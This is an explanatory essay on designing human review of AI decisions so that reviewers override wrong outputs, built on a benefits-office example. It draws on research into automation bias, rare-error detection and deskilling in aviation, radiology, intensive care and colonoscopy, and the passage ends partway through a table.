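# Designing human review of AI output so that people override it when it is wrong

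## What a review step is, and what it means for an override to work

In human review of AI output, a person, called the reviewer, examines what an AI system has produced and can accept, change or reject it. A decision to change or reject the output is called an override. Organisations use human review in benefits administration, medical diagnosis, recruitment and lending, usually because a wrong output could harm someone. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

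Review is a form of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is demanding, since an organisation can appoint a reviewer, write the role into a procedure and collect thousands of signatures without preventing any harm. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning behind an output. According to its survey of the literature, reviewers who must approve every output gradually stop questioning and just sign off when they have too much to read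 or when the output is fluent enough.

### From the output to its effect

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to read claims and decide whether to grant or refuse each one. The system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 50 of them are wrong, meaning that a careful caseworker with the full file and the rules would have decided the other way. The example assumes that each claim has a right answer, which someone with enough time could establish. Real offices seldom have such a clear standard. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, scored a model against labels that human coders had assigned, and acknowledged that some of those labels may be wrong.

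One of the 50 wrong decisions concerns a woman with irregular part-time earnings who claims housing support. The system treats one good month as her normal income and produces a refusal. If nobody intervenes, she receives a refusal letter and then no payment. A reviewer can intervene at three points in this process.

The refusal can be only a proposal until a reviewer approves it, so that nothing reaches the claimant before then. Researchers call the reviewer's position "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review. This happens because reading takes so long. At ten minutes a file, reading 1,000 files a day takes about 167 hours, the full working day of more than twenty people.

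A reviewer "on the loop" watches while the system acts and interrupts when something looks wrong. The refusal now goes out unless someone stops it, so a watcher who stops working lets every error through instead of holding up the queue, as an approver would. Watching also requires some signal that separates a bad decision from an unusual one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. The woman's earnings are unusual, but so are those of many claimants whom the system treats correctly.

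An auditor can still examine the decision after the letter has gone out. The office may audit every decision or a sample, on a schedule or only when a claimant objects. Legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists these variants in her contribution to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a 2025 seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. An audit can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, but the woman will still have gone weeks without support. An auditor who reads forty refusals side by side may notice a pattern, such as the system mishandling irregular earnings, that a colleague approving them one at a time could easily miss. In a more distant version, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "over the loop", reviewers look at aggregate performance instead of individual files. This works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

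The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) on the period before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm then. Most offices would still do well to combine positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing them according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people and monitoring for the rest. Review at one position can also inform the others. In the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer who keeps correcting the same mistake reports it to the developers, who can retrain or redesign the system.

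### Having a control, using it, and using it on the right cases

People who say that "a human can override the system" may mean any of three things. They may mean that the screen has an override button and the rules permit pressing it, that reviewers do press it, or that reviewers press it when the system is wrong. Only the third protects the woman with irregular earnings, and the first two can be true without the third.

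The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether reviewers can override an output, whether they do, and whether they do so in the right cases. For the first, it has items on whether the override button is easy to reach and whether the reviewer's task description explicitly mentions overriding. For the second and third, it proposes override frequency and error detection rate as indicators. An organisation can satisfy the button and task description items in an afternoon, but measuring the error detection rate takes far more work because someone has to find out which outputs were wrong.

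An override control may have no effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for two imaginary teams in the benefits office, each of which reviews all 1,000 of a day's decisions and overrides 50. Since every decision is a grant or a refusal, an override turns one into the other.

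| Output | Reviewer's decision | Result | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | A correct decision stands | 940 | 905 |
| Right | Overrides | A correct decision becomes wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong | Accepts | An error reaches the claimant | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong | Overrides | The reviewer corrects an error | 40 | 5 |

Three rates describe how a team uses overrides. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers override, and it is 5% for both teams. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they override. Team A catches 40 of the 50 wrong outputs (80%), and Team B catches 5 (10%). The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. It is about 1% for Team A (10 of 950) and nearly 5% for Team B (45 of 950).

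Without review, 50 decisions would be wrong. Team A's review cuts that number to 20 and Team B's raises it to 90, but a manager who looked only at the override rate would think the teams equally vigilant. Team B chooses which cases to override only slightly better than chance, since a team that overrode 5% of the files at random would catch two or three errors on an average day. The override rate combines the other two rates, weighted by how common errors are, so it cannot replace either. A low override rate may come from an excellent system or from a reviewer who has stopped reading, while a high one may come from a poor system. The EDPS advises against putting into production any system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

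Team B is an extreme case, but real oversight can do the same kind of damage. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, reports that people rely on AI both too much and too little, and that oversight sometimes introduces errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. A design that only makes people override more often could therefore make the final outputs worse.

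Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the reviewer's task using signal detection theory, which explains how observers tell a signal from background noise. In their account, the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when the evidence is strong enough. A reviewer who intervenes on weaker evidence will catch more wrong outputs but also override more correct ones. Better cues, or more skill in reading them, can help the reviewer catch more wrong outputs while overriding fewer correct ones. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish error detection, where the reviewer finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, from synergy, where the reviewer also leaves good outputs alone, to the point where the person and system together do better than either would alone.

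### Words for the ways reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard wording from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues: "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer approves the woman's refusal because the system proposed it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the office has the system mark doubtful claims and a reviewer approves a mistaken one that was left unmarked.

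Complacency is checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. It is not sharply separated from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper regards the weak form as close to complacency. The distinction matters for design because a prompt to open the payslips may help a reviewer who has not looked at them but will do little for one who has read them and still defers.

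### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to achieve it. They reason that a person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows about the harm and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to. They don't list competence separately because it works through the other conditions. A skilled reviewer knows more and uses the available powers better.

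Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its consequences. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, however well its members understood the problem.

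Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category. The EDPS reports that the way the system presented its results made it hard for advisers to judge whether a category was accurate or suited the job seeker. Advisers also had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so the review step fell short on causal power as well.

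Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through, which requires a fit state of mind and the ability to keep paying attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The EDPS reports that American accident investigators also faulted Uber's system design, which did too little to detect or offset such distraction. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that if supervising a hypothetical fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however conscientious the supervisor is.

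A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. More ordinary failures don't require malice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had declared, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices before they went out. The EDPS attributes the lack of proper checking to internal policies and targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Staff were therefore aiming for volume, even if they wished claimants no harm.

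These are a regulator's short summaries, chosen to illustrate a point, and each failure probably had more than one cause. When the EDPS restates the list, it also replaces self-control with "agency", the reviewer's ability to override when appropriate, which it connects with fear of the consequences. An exhausted reviewer and a frightened one may both approve the woman's refusal, but a shorter shift would help only the exhausted one.

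According to Sterz and colleagues, three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An effective reviewer also meets the fourth, fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks any of the first three is therefore not morally responsible for the errors that get through, even if they signed the file. Organisations may still blame that person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss domains, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who absorbs responsibility without having meaningful control, a "moral crumple zone".

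The definition is hard to use as a test of a particular office because it asks for "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness comes in degrees and that they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. After a missed error, one can always conclude that the reviewer's knowledge was insufficient. Gaube and colleagues make the knowledge requirement easier to check by dividing it into three questions: whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. For the refused housing claim, an office could ask whether the screen shows several months of earnings or only one, whether reviewers look at them, and whether they know what the rules say about irregular income.

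## Why competent people accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer who approves the mistaken refusal of the housing claim may know the rules on irregular income well and have the woman's payslips one click away. Given only the file, the same reviewer would probably open several months of payslips and work out an average, but with a refusal already on the screen, they may approve it within a minute.

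Automation bias begins when the recommendation arrives before the reviewer has formed a view. It anchors their judgement, so their thinking starts from the recommendation and tends to stay near it. The reviewer checks whether the refusal looks wrong instead of working out the woman's normal income, and the refusal doesn't look wrong if its income figure matches one of her payslips. They therefore search for less evidence, especially evidence against the refusal. If they find a much lower payslip, they may suspect that they have misread the file or forgotten a rule before they suspect that the system is wrong.

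Aviation Today (2000), in an article on experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, lists several reasons why people accept wrong recommendations. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and feel less responsible for the result. They also tend to treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Self-doubt is another possible cause, according to the article. A pilot who has not followed events closely may assume that he has fallen behind when the hardware or software is at fault. Attention also fades over a long shift, but the other causes can be present from the start.

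It can even be sensible for reviewers to doubt themselves first. Suppose that the benefits system decides 95% of claims correctly, that a reviewer reading quickly would decide 90% correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system will be right on 9.5% of claims (0.95 × 0.10) and only the reviewer on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90), so they will disagree on 14%. The system will be right in about two-thirds of those disagreements, and a reviewer who always deferred to it would make fewer mistakes than one who always overrode it.

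But a reviewer who has read all the payslips and is 99% reliable on this claim would be right in about 84% of disagreements with a system that is still 95% accurate. The reviewer therefore needs to know how reliable both they and the system are on this kind of claim, and the system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. A reviewer who reads less carefully because the system is usually right also becomes less reliable, which makes deferring to the system look more sensible.

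### Errors that appear with the aid

In the best-known early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid to people who performed it without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this line of research, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

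The researchers warned the aided group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Both were on the same screen as the aid's instructions, so participants could have caught a wrong instruction by checking them. Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. (Skitka's report also gives 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, which does not fit an average of 2.44 misses.) The aided group followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison figure because the unaided group received no instructions from the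 aid.

Participants guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain the result. Those who said the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. They apparently gained no spare capacity from this, since they found the session as difficult as the unaided group did and tracked the moving target no better.

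The aid still helped overall. Aided participants responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and unaided participants to 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the averages were 83 with it and 72 without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves, for the 12 events where it failed, fewer than 6 correct responses with the aid and nearly 12 without it. The abstract of the 1999 article says that unaided participants did better, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. If both groups had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. An organisation can gain from an AI system on average while its reviewers miss many of the system's errors, so a good average is little evidence of good review.

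Aviation Today also describes simulated flights with pilots, who may care more about an imaginary aircraft than students in a laboratory do. During the flights, the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway, even though they later stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

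Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied professional pilots and found that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Reviewers may similarly be sincere when they report checking something they never looked at, so an office will learn little by asking its staff whether they check the evidence. Pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and their own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

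### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

To find out whether people in the flight simulation had overlooked the contrary evidence or discounted it, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed readers all the evidence. In one, seventy students imagined being pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport.

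On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average was 0.01. They generally chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Averages were also close to zero in two other scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges before acting, rather than dismissing them as inferior to the computer. This matches the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, and Skitka expected it to be the easier of the two problems to fix.

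The scenarios probably overstate how well people perform. Each one spelled out the contradiction and gave exact reliability figures, whereas a reviewer who opens a payslip has to notice the contradiction and guess how reliable the system is. Students also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario, their scores formed two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students tended to follow the one that recommended acting. A readiness to act may therefore explain some of the wrong button presses in the flight simulation, where the aid always proposed an action.

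In another experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulation alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the lesson about the errors reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had only been told they could verify. None of the measures reduced the number of missed events. Pairs did no better than people working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. An organisation that adds a second signature to a review step should not assume that the second person will catch what the first missed.

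### Experience and training

Students have little expertise to protect them from wrong recommendations. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

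| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The left-hand column also shows that nobody was simply copying the suggestions, because a radiologist who gives a wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have departed from it. The inexperienced readers therefore overrode about 20% of correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they reached the correct rating in about 20% of cases. They may have rejected more wrong suggestions than that, because a reader can replace one wrong category with another, but the final rating is then still wrong. The very experienced readers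 overrode about 18% of correct suggestions and corrected at least 45% of wrong ones, so they were far better at distinguishing the two.

The drop between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. Correct suggestions presumably improved their accuracy, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to read even without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI in the experiment was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment showed that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists, but it cannot show how many errors they would let through in today's clinics.

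In a later eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts, according to Sánchez. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases for less time with AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but the specialists made the same kind of omission errors that Skitka and colleagues found in students. Both studies also suggest that people look less when the machine flags nothing.

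If experience doesn't fully protect people, training in the weaknesses of AI might. Qazi, Ali and colleagues described a randomised trial with physicians in *Trust or Verify* (2025) and reported its results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

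Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. However, the researchers report a loss of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The two figures differ because the larger one is adjusted. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily put somewhat stronger or more experienced people in one group, and the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of such differences. Here it widened the gap by 2.4 points. In an ordinary additive model, this means that the physicians who received flawed advice would be expected to score about 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. Adjustment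 also widened the gap in how often a physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 14.4 points (90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice) to 18.3.

Both estimates average over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, around 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. Even that average includes physicians who never consulted the model.

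The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. In Skitka's simulation, a lesson about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, and the 20-hour course could have had a similar effect. A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its AI-trained participants warning cues as well.

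There is also evidence from hiring, where it is often harder to say whether a recommendation is right or wrong than in aviation or medicine. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in language models, summarises a study in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI and followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases. Without AI, people selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates, which shows that the recommendations produced the imbalance, not the participants' existing preferences.

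A recruiter may also be less likely to notice this kind of error than a radiologist is to notice a wrong category. Each choice between two plausible candidates can look reasonable, and the bias shows only when someone tallies many choices together, so telling the recruiter to look harder at each application might change little.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A confident but mistaken diagnosis from a textbook or a senior colleague may also mislead a physician. If they are right, the trial by Qazi and colleagues measured the harm of bad advice, and calling the result automation bias blames the machine for something any adviser could have caused. The trial cannot test this objection because both groups received their advice from the same AI model.

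An experiment could separate the explanations by giving physicians the same cases and identical wrong advice, while randomly telling some that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Another group would get no advice, to show how well physicians do on their own. If physicians who believe the advice came from an AI make more mistakes or check other sources less, then that belief adds to the problem. If both groups with advice do equally badly, the problem is how people take advice in general.

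Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This supports the objection, at least for commission errors by physicians. However, this single experiment varied only the label on the advice, so it did not test other differences between AI and human advisers. A colleague can hesitate, answer questions and admit to a guess, while a language model may give good and bad answers in the same confident tone. An AI system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of files, which few human advisers could do.

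The objection applies less well to omission errors. When the aid in the flight simulation stayed silent, participants had no wrong statement to believe, yet they still missed far more events than people without an aid. But a human partner might have had the same effect. Skitka cites research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A fair test would replace the automated aid with a human spotter who misses the same events.

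The woman with irregular earnings loses her benefit whichever explanation is correct, but the remedy may differ. If reviewers trust machines too much, telling them how often machines fail should help. The participants in the flight simulation had heard such a warning, and even thought the aid less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about the causes of these errors and lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

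### When people do reject bad advice

People sometimes catch most of an AI's errors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient monitor, a paper chart and a screen for AI recommendations. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by choosing hourly doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They recorded their own doses, saw a recommendation presented as the AI's and then chose again. The researchers then asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers supplied the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe.

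The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract compares the 29% with a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes those cases, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

A catch rate of 83% is impressive, but a false override rate of 29% would be a serious problem in many settings. In the benefits office, with 50 wrong decisions among 1,000, reviewers with these rates would correct about 41 errors and reverse about 275 correct decisions. But in intensive care, when a physician stops a safe recommendation, the patient gets the physician's own dose, which may be just as good because there is often no agreed best dose for sepsis. The physicians' initial prescriptions varied widely.

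Several features of the simulation made rejection easier. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. They told participants that the system had not yet been tested on new patients as they came in. Physicians faced no time pressure, and the direct question about stopping the dose may have prompted them to look for danger. Perhaps most importantly, the physicians had examined the patient and committed to a dose before the AI could anchor their judgement. The researchers did not vary these features separately, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

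Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest that they recognised the bad recommendations by comparing them with what they already knew about the patient. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor. This fits Skitka's view that people go wrong mainly by failing to gather evidence, since these physicians had gathered it before they saw the advice. It also suggests that they might have missed an error close enough to their own dose not to surprise them.

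Physicians still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. Unsafe recommendations moved the dose of the blood-pressure drug by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 for safe ones, which were usually closer to what the physician had already chosen. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for senior help. Making it easy to get a second opinion may therefore catch some errors that reviewers would miss if they could only accept or reject.

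Another person could also talk physicians out of an override, though rarely. In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, first decided to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead.

Competent people can also gain too little from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial's researchers suggested that physicians may have prompted the model badly, anchored on their own first diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. If anchoring was part of the cause, forming one's own view first has a drawback as well as a benefit.

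Sánchez proposes that whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation depends largely on how hard it is to check. A physician can inspect a highlighted spot on an image at once, whereas checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would help explain why the same reviewer might catch one error and approve another. The reviewer can quickly check the refusal of the housing claim if the screen shows six months of the woman's earnings beside the income figure the system used. If the reviewer has to piece together her income from separate documents, checking takes about as long as deciding the claim from scratch.

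## Rare errors, long queues and the choice of cases to review

Suppose developers improve the benefits system until it makes 10 wrong decisions a day instead of 50. Fewer claimants receive wrong letters, but the remaining errors are harder to catch. A reviewer now sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, and someone who approves twenty files in a row without opening a payslip will usually have approved no wrong decisions.

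The problem is older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. As *Flow-by-Flow* summarises her argument, automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work that suits them least. In the benefits office, caseworkers once learned the rules from routine claims. The system now settles those claims, and the reviewer has to recognise the odd one that it has misread.

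Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that automation can make people complacent when its reliability stays constant. Their participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and the system's reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment depended on having other tasks, probably because people moved their attention to whatever seemed to need it more.

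An office could apply this by giving reviewers hours in which they only review, instead of asking them to approve files between phone calls. But this kind of experiment cannot show whether those reviewers would stay alert for months. The researchers also varied how steady the reliability was, which is different from how high it was. A later research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it.

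### Why people miss rare errors

Better evidence on rarity comes from experiments in which people search images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the researchers cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it doesn't require extreme rarity. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The benefits system's original error rate of 5% is within that range.

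Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found it in people who had just learned to look for weapons in luggage (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013), and other researchers have found it in radiologists.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss three possible causes. People may give up sooner and so inspect less of the display. They may demand stronger evidence before calling something a target. Or their eyes may be less drawn to the features of targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that people who search for rare targets typically also raise fewer false alarms, which fits a stricter standard of evidence. Habit may also contribute, since someone who has answered "nothing there" fifty times can give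 the same answer before thinking. Letting people take back their last answer removed the effect in some experiments, but not in three that used realistic X-ray images of luggage.

The rarity of each kind of error seems to matter, along with the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these rare items only 27% of the time, but they spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. In the benefits office, 50 wrong decisions a day might include 30 caused by missing documents and only one caused by irregular earnings. Reviewers could become good at finding missing documents, and feel vigilant, but still approve the refusal of the woman's housing claim.

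These experiments used images, whereas a benefits reviewer mostly reads documents and applies rules, so the effect may be larger or smaller in benefits review. Giving up early seems the cause most likely to apply to documents too, because a reviewer who rarely finds anything wrong in the third payslip will probably stop opening it.

None of this is a reason to prefer a less accurate system. With 10 errors a day, even reviewers who caught nothing would let through only 10, the same number that Team A let through when it caught 80% of 50. But more errors can get through if the organisation also uses the better system for more decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the number of undetected errors as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the catch rate. Suppose the office uses the improved system, with its 1% error rate, to decide 5,000 claims a day,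 and the catch rate falls to 40%. There are again 50 errors a day, but 30 get through instead of 10.

The office would probably not notice, because it counts only the errors that reviewers catch, *Vpd*, and this number has fallen from 40 to 20. A manager who saw half as many corrections would rightly conclude that the system had improved, but would also mistakenly conclude that fewer claimants were receiving wrong decisions.

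### Losing skill and keeping it

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who use such a system get worse at examinations without it.

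They compared unaided colonoscopies in four Polish centres during the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists who took part found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for part of the difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

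A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
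|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

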